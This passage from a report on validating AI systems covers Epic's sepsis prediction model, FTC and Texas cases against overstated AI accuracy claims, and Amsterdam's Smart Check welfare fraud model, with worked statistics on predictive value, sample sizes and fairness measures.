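| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis, which is its specificity. Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The researchers reported the same percentages.

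An alert is most useful when staff would otherwise have acted too late. Of the patients the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. Treatment was late for roughly 870 patients in all, and the model flagged about one in five of them. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in 38 hospital stays for each of those 183 patients.

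### Why only one alert in eight was right

A false alarm rate of 17% may sound tolerable, but most patients don't have sepsis, so even a modest rate produces many false alarms. In 1,000 stays, about 70 involve sepsis and 930 do not. The model flags 33% of the 70, which is 23, and 17% of the 930, which is 158. That makes 181 alerts, of which 23, or about one in eight, are right. In general, if p is the share of stays with sepsis:

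positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Even if the model had flagged all 70 sepsis cases with the same false alarm rate, only 70 of its 228 alerts (31%) would have been right. For half the alerts to be right at the original sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 2.5%.

The same base rate makes another of the model's results look better than it is. When the model gave no alert, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time. But 93% of all stays were free of sepsis, so a doctor who assumed that nobody had it would have been right almost as often.

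### Why the results differed

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the gap to two choices Epic made in developing the model. He did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to recognise cases that clinicians had already recognised. This is a problem of construct validity, because hospitals wanted help with the cases that clinicians miss.

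The choice of which scores to count mattered even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same version on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They kept the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only the cut-off time for scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
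|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had sepsis, when a warning is too late. The second row's method and result are close to those of the 2021 study. The third row counts only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. On those scores, the model did no better than chance. The AI RMF recommends testing in conditions like those of deployment, which here would mean counting only scores that staff could still have learned something from.

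The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 suggests that the clinicians' own decisions were leaking into the model's scores. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 10:00 and order antibiotics. Because the model uses antibiotics as an input, the patient's score would jump at 10:15. If the patient then met the formal criteria at 11:00, a test that counted every score before that time would credit the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had suspected sepsis first. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered treatment or tests before the patient met the criteria.

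Part of the fall occurs because the model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with their own basic model, which ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the AUC of Epic's model. Their method may also exaggerate the fall slightly, because it uses each patient's highest score, and a patient whom doctors treat early has had less time to reach a high one. Even so, the result is not evidence that the first version warned staff of cases they had not yet noticed.

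Michigan was not one of the three health systems that supplied Epic's data, so differences between patients matter too. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of several hospitals, in which the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Large university hospitals tend to have many of all three.

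### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model. It also called the threshold of 6 relatively low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than the 1,709 sepsis cases it missed at 6. Raising the threshold could not have improved the AUC, because the AUC takes every threshold into account.

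In a statement to TechTarget, Epic argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The point is fair, since a hospital may accept many false alarms to save a life. But the study could not show that an alert would have changed those patients' treatment, and staff who receive dozens of alerts for each useful one may start to ignore them.

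Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs and that accuracy figures were on its website for customers. With that access, hospitals could check the model, but they had to do it themselves. An editorial published with the study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to do this, and that proprietary models need external validation before widespread use.

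The best evidence for the model would be fewer deaths. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to lower mortality among sepsis patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) knew of only one published study suggesting that the model had improved outcomes. That study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, mortality among recorded cases would fall even if treatment did not improve.

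### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, which it said had not existed when it developed the first model. The new version combines many decision trees instead of a single formula, and hospitals can train it on their own patients.

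Outsiders continued to publish tests of the first version after the second came out. For example, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among several that found the first version poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

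Wong, Currey and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, then tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. The new version therefore seems to depend much less than the old one on what clinicians already knew.

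False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right. Michigan had the lowest figure, almost the same as the 12% from 2021. This could happen even with a better model because the share of alerts that are right, called positive predictive value, depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common sepsis is. Sensitivity had nearly doubled, from 33% to 60%, but specificity was still 83%, and under the new definition only 4% of encounters involved sepsis instead of 7%.

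The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

To catch the same share of cases, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have far more false alarms or missed cases than it expected.

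### How the choice of test still changes the score

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, after training it on local records. They evaluated it against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition, although the patients and the model's scores were the same. Anyone reporting the model's accuracy therefore has to state which definition they used.

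A reported AUC also needs a description of the patients it covers. About two-thirds of those encounters were emergency visits by people who were not admitted, many of whom were probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.92 for these visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall AUC of 0.89 is therefore a poor guide to how well the model ranks patients on a ward.

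Dutta and colleagues concluded that the results did not weaken significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis. This holds for scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But with scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the second version may still benefit from some clinical suspicion.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop, which appeared when the researchers changed the unit they were scoring. They tested the second version of the model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. With the usual method of scoring one result per hospitalisation, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one.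 When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the eight hours before onset and ignores false alerts from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis often stay only a few hours, which leaves little time for false alerts. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time. However, its results depend on choices such as the eight-hour limit and are not always so low. Wong, Currey and colleagues scored individual predictions over 12 hours and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for their locally tuned versions.

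Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. The muting rule is part of the hospital's set-up, so validating the model alone would miss its effect.

Even a correct alert may come too late to help. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset as Sepsis-3 defines it, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. But Sepsis-3 may place the onset late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics on average seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Doctors on a busy ward may notice less than clinicians reading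 written cases.

Epic now cites the four-system study as independent validation of its current model, according to TechTarget. The study supports the claim that the second version is better than the first at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. However, the study was not designed to show whether patients live longer, and it advises every hospital to validate the model locally before relying on it. Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

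### Recalls of AI medical devices

Hospitals often use prediction algorithms with little regulatory review or outside scrutiny, as MedCity News (2021) reported at the time of the Michigan study. But companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a product as a medical device. Nearly all AI devices get it through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That route does not require testing the device on new patients.

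Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of them (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. They issued 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

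Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, this would mean about 10% of the others were. Recalls were even more strongly associated with a device belonging to a publicly traded company (odds ratio 5.9).

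The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers. Lee and colleagues took them from public FDA records, so others can repeat the count. The association is harder to interpret. Some companies may have tested their devices without reporting it in the public summary, and companies that skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways. A recall also depends on someone noticing a fault, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

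Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require tests on new patients, or grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. For a product like the first sepsis model, such a rule would need to specify which predictions count, because that choice could change the AUC from 0.87 to 0.47 at the same hospital and with the same definition of sepsis.

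## Accuracy claims challenged by US regulators

A company that advertises an accuracy figure in the United States needs evidence for it, even if the FDA never reviews its product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency challenges both false claims and claims made without adequate evidence. States have similar laws.

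In 2024 and 2025, regulators used these laws against the sellers of an AI-text detector, face recognition software and a program that summarises hospital records. All three companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the regulators' evidence.

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, then called Content at Scale, sold a tool that highlighted sentences likely to be AI-generated. Unlimited use cost $49 a month, and the customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers. On its website, the company advertised "98.3% accuracy" on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

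The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, traced the figure to an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had built a detector for academic writing and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on separate academic and non-academic texts and published the model and results online. Workado used their model and advertised their result for academic text, but ran no tests on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted.

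The students' results were much worse for non-academic text, where the best accuracy was 74.5% and the detector recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

But 53% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-generated texts it identified. Accuracy also counts the human texts it correctly did not flag. If the 53.2% sensitivity and 74.5% accuracy come from the same test, and half the texts were human, the detector must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly ((53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5), compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

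The coin comparison is fair for customers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human, and the complaint uses it in that sense. A student worried about a false accusation of cheating would care more about how often the detector flags human writing. But 53% and 74.5% are both far below the advertised figure, so the FTC's case did not depend on its loose use of "accuracy".

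The 98.3% was a real result for one kind of text, but Workado presented it as a result for another kind. The supplier of the benefits chatbot would be doing the same if it advertised the chatbot's 97% accuracy on the lawyers' questions as the accuracy that claimants could expect.

### IntelliVision and "zero" bias

IntelliVision's face recognition software scans people's faces to give them access to home security systems and smart-home panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company claimed on its website that the software had "Zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces". The company also told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market, and advertised that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video.

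According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and created multiple variants of those images. Variants can help a model handle different angles and lighting, but they add no new people, so they would not correct a shortage of, for example, East African women in the original images.

The FTC also had independent measurements from NIST, which tests face recognition algorithms and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 they were not among NIST's 100 best for false non-matches, in which the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. This error can lock a resident out, while a false match, in which the software mistakes one person for another, could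 let a stranger in.

The complaint does not give the size of the differences between groups, but the size hardly matters for a claim of "zero" bias, because no test of limited size can show that two error rates are exactly equal. A test can only show that any difference is probably smaller than some margin. The FTC also found IntelliVision's anti-spoofing claim too absolute, because the company's tests were not sufficient to show that the system "cannot be fooled".

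In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) voted for the settlement but raised a reasonable objection to treating unequal error rates as proof of bias, because people disagree about what the word means. Bias might also refer to the developers' intentions, or to how carefully they tried to avoid artificial disparities, and he did not want the FTC to choose a definition. Because IntelliVision had not chosen one, he concluded that it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates, which a reasonable customer could expect.

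Companies have good reason to define the terms they use in accuracy claims. IntelliVision could have published its false match rates for men and women, along with the test used, the date and the margin of error. Customers could then have checked those rates against NIST's results.

Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that the settlement became final in January 2025. The FTC's order requires IntelliVision to support any claim about accuracy, bias or spoofing with "competent and reliable testing". The company must record both the number of images in each test and the number of different people in them, so variants of the same image can no longer make a dataset look larger than it is.

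### Competent and reliable evidence

The FTC's final order against Workado, issued on 21 August 2025, uses the slightly broader phrase "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated this evidence objectively, and professionals must generally accept that it gives accurate and reliable results. Where professionals would expect scientific evidence, only tests, analyses, research or studies count.

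The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" to show that the claim is true when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence. Workado could not rely on one favourable test and ignore three unfavourable ones. Workado must have the evidence each time it makes the claim, including the first, so it could not use a good result from June to support an advertisement from March.

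The order also lists the records that Workado must keep, including:

- the test data and where they came from
- the reasons for the choice of methods and metrics
- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analyses, including preliminary ones
- any evidence that calls the claim into question, such as customer complaints

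Much of this list resembles Map 2.3 and Measure 2.1 of the AI RMF. But companies can ignore the AI RMF or follow only parts of it, whereas Section 5 is mandatory. Once an order is final, each violation of it can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's 2025 announcement.

The AI RMF also starts from a system's risks, while the FTC starts from what the company told its customers and asks whether the evidence supports it. A bolder claim therefore needs stronger evidence, but a company can also claim less and need less evidence. If Workado had published no accuracy figure, it would not have needed evidence for one, while an organisation following the AI RMF would still have had to measure how well the detector worked.

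Neither the law nor the framework sets a minimum sample size, and neither order requires independent testing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy both asked the FTC to require Workado to have its detector tested independently. The FTC replied that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order already protected consumers adequately.

Customers may not see the evidence either. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (May 2025) described a rule requiring Workado to post a statement of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such rule, although its definitions still refer to one by title. Workado must keep its test records and give them to the FTC on request, but customers can read them only if the company chooses to share them.

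### Pieces and one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment from their records. A mistake in a summary could mislead a doctor or nurse who reads it. Pieces therefore advertised a "severe hallucination rate". Hallucinations are false statements that an AI system presents as fact.

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The announcement cited the company's "commitment to the NIST framework". Pieces later advertised a rate of less than one in 100,000.

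The Texas Attorney General investigated the later claim under the state's consumer protection law. When the office announced a settlement in September 2024, it called Pieces' metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. The announcement includes no measured error rate to compare with the advertised one, so there is much less public evidence than in the Workado and IntelliVision cases.

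The settlement requires Pieces to disclose what any metric in its marketing means and how the company calculated it. Pieces also agreed to ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on its products. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Healthcare Dive reported, however, that Pieces said in a release that this was not a financial settlement.

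In a statement to HIPAA Journal, Pieces said it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the Attorney General's office of misrepresenting the five-year agreement. Smarter Technologies, another Dallas company, bought Pieces in 2025 and used its technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

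The disclosure rule is useful because the hallucination rate depends heavily on definitions. In a small review of AI-written discharge summaries reported by Stanford University (2026), one physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it did not mention that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk, which shows that clinicians can disagree about severity. The mistake was also an omission, which a hallucination rate would normally leave out.

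### How many summaries someone would have to check

The benefits office used the chance of an error-free sample, (1 − p)^n, to work out how many replies to grade. The same formula gives a simple rule for summaries, where p is the share with a severe hallucination and n is the number that clinicians check at random. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would be even less likely to produce such a clean result:

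(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. To support a rate below one in 100,000, clinicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination. That is 100 times as many cases as the benefits office needed for a limit of one in 1,000.

If the clinicians find one severe hallucination, the calculation has to use the chance of finding at most one:

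(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≈ e^(−np) × (1 + np)

This falls to 5% when np is about 4.74, so the sample must grow to about 474,000. Reviewers may also miss errors. If they catch 80% of severe hallucinations, they will see an error rate of 0.8p, and each sample size must be divided by 0.8.

| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed if reviewers catch every one | Summaries needed if reviewers catch 80% |
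|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 593,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 787,000 |

These numbers apply if the company fixes the sample size in advance, the sampled summaries are representative of those the claim covers, and the software does not change during the test. For the last column, the company must also know how many errors its reviewers miss. It could find out by planting severe errors in some summaries and counting how many the reviewers catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

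The calculation also assumes that the summaries are independent, which is doubtful here. A million summaries for 72,000 patients is about 14 per patient. If the software misreads an allergy in one summary, it may repeat the mistake until the patient goes home. In the extreme case, where a patient's summaries are either all right or all wrong, 14 summaries provide no more evidence than one. In that case, even if clinicians had checked all million summaries and found no errors, the result would support only the claim that the error rate is below about one in 24,000.

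A good product could easily fail the test that allows zero errors. If the true rate were one in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 would still have a 78% chance of containing at least one severe hallucination. For a 95% chance of finding none, the true rate would have to be about one in 5.8 million. A company whose product only just meets its claim should therefore plan for a much larger sample.

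Checking summaries for errors is also slow. Researchers at UMass Amherst and the company Mendel found that a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Looking only for severe errors would be faster, but even at five minutes per summary it would take about 14 years.

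Mendel's own software found hallucinations that the experts had missed, though it also tended to overestimate how many there were. The researchers suggested running it first and having experts review the results. That would save time, but the experts might never see a severe error that the software missed, so the company would also have to measure the software's miss rate.

Reports from ordinary use could also provide evidence for the advertised rate. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If hospital staff had reported no severe hallucinations in any of them, and the summaries were independent, this would support the rate as long as staff would have caught and reported at least one severe error in 18. The company would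 have to show that staff were this likely to report an error, because busy staff may miss a mistake or correct it without reporting it.

The advertised rate could have been supported, but only with a huge review or good evidence about how often staff report mistakes. Small studies cannot settle the question. Stanford's review covered 100 summaries and recorded no severe harm, which by the same formula rules out only rates above about 3%. Similarly, developers of driverless cars need a very large number of miles to show that their cars cause few fatal crashes.

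### FTC policy on AI claims in 2026

The FTC also wants to use Section 5 against companies that quietly change what their models produce. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 1 July 2026, says that a company may be deceiving customers if it steers a system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The company may avoid deceiving them by truthfully stating the model's aims.

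The FTC's proposal came from Executive Order 14365, which told the agency to explain when its powers override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier FTC initiatives on AI largely concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as extending the law on deception from statements about a product to the design of the model.

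The older rule still applies. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) reports that the proposal repeats that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and refers to earlier cases about performance claims. A company that made Workado's 98.3% accuracy claim today on the same evidence would still be taking a legal risk.

Critics objected mainly to the part about state laws. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC has no authority to override these laws and had not shown why complying with them would deceive anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics thought the discussion was so brief that it might mislead companies and courts. It suggested that the FTC might be making a much narrower point, that complying with a state law is no defence against a charge of deception.

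The proposal could also complicate work on fairness. Suppose a company finds that its hiring software gives older applicants lower scores, and raises them. If the original scores underestimated how well older people do the job, the change makes the software more accurate. But if the company equalised the scores to meet a legal requirement, regardless of the effect on accuracy, the FTC might call that undisclosed steering. Telling these cases apart would require data on how well the people hired performed, and those data would not cover rejected applicants.

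## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its live pilot

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city followed most of the advice then available on responsible AI, and its early tests suggested that the model was fairer and more accurate than its caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications, got worse results and abandoned it.

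The city opened the project to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in June 2025. It gave them documents, code and several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back the totals.

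### What the city wanted from the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. A city adviser said in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), on the Pulitzer Center's site, that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

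Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening from caseworkers, send fewer people to investigators and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city projected it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to prevent debt, because people who are overpaid have to return the money.

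The city also knew how badly such systems could go wrong. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### The evidence before the pilot

By early 2023, the city had five kinds of evidence to support its plan:

- An interpretable model: Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a person's risk score. It had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.
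- Excluded attributes: the model did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers avoided inputs such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity.
- Reviews: the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights.
- Consultation: staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare.
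- Bias tests: the city compared how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups, and did the same for its caseworkers.

Only the bias tests measured the model's behaviour. An interpretable model can still be wrong, and leaving out an attribute does not guarantee equal treatment. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) says biases often arise because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check's inputs did not include nationality, yet its first version wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones.

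*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a similar result from a Latin American country's child-welfare model. The model's developers deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received a higher average risk score than other children (1.0 against 0.78). Leaving out the attribute only made the gap harder to monitor. A gap in scores could reflect a real difference in risk, but nobody can check whether it does without recording who belongs to which group.

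In March 2022, before the bias tests had produced any results, the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but continued the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development.

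### Four measures of fairness

For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city could have compared groups in several ways. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

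| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse than Dutch applicants on every measure except the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong. That rate was higher for Dutch applicants.

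The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly concerned with efficiency. But equal shares can still be unequal for people who have done nothing wrong. If p is the share of a group that needs investigating, the measures are related like this:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate

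Based on the table and the city's own labels, p is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups, the model would have flagged 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants among those who needed no investigation.

The equation also shows why a model that makes wrong flags cannot be equal on all four measures when p differs between groups. A more accurate model could narrow every gap in the table, although it could not close them all, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing one gap will always increase another.

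These calculations depend on the labels. The city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement, so part of the difference between 47% and 60% may come from how people labelled the applications.

On the city's chosen measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

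### How reweighting can work on past cases and fail on new ones

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations, so that some cases counted for more than others during training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, including any indirect link through other inputs.

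In an invented example, a city has 100 past cases from each group, and its model uses only whether an applicant has several addresses on file or large savings. The model flags any type of application for which more than half of the past cases needed investigation. The city then counts each case as 1.2 or 0.8 cases, adjusting up or down as Amsterdam did.

| Type of application | Western: needed investigation / did not | Non-Western: needed investigation / did not | Share that needed it | Share after reweighting |
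|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several addresses | 5 / 5 | 22 / 18 | 54% | 48% |
| Large savings | 20 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 67% | 67% |
| Neither | 10 / 50 | 6 / 24 | 18% | 20% |

Before reweighting, the model flags people with several addresses and people with large savings. It wrongly flags 15 Western applicants (5 with several addresses and 10 with large savings) and 28 non-Western applicants (18 and 10). After reweighting, people with several addresses fall below the 50% threshold, so the model flags only those with large savings. It wrongly flags 10 people in each group, so the false positive shares are equal.

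Then the model goes live, and 100 new people from each group apply. Thirty Western applicants have large savings, compared with 15 non-Western applicants. Most have a harmless explanation, and 6 of the 30 and 3 of the 15 need investigation. The model wrongly flags the other 24 Western and 12 non-Western applicants.

The model applied the same rule to past and new cases, but the past cases were ones that caseworkers had already found suspicious, while the new ones included everyone who applied. Amsterdam's training data had the same problem. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

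Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on Amsterdam's earlier data. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and was better than staff at identifying applications to investigate.

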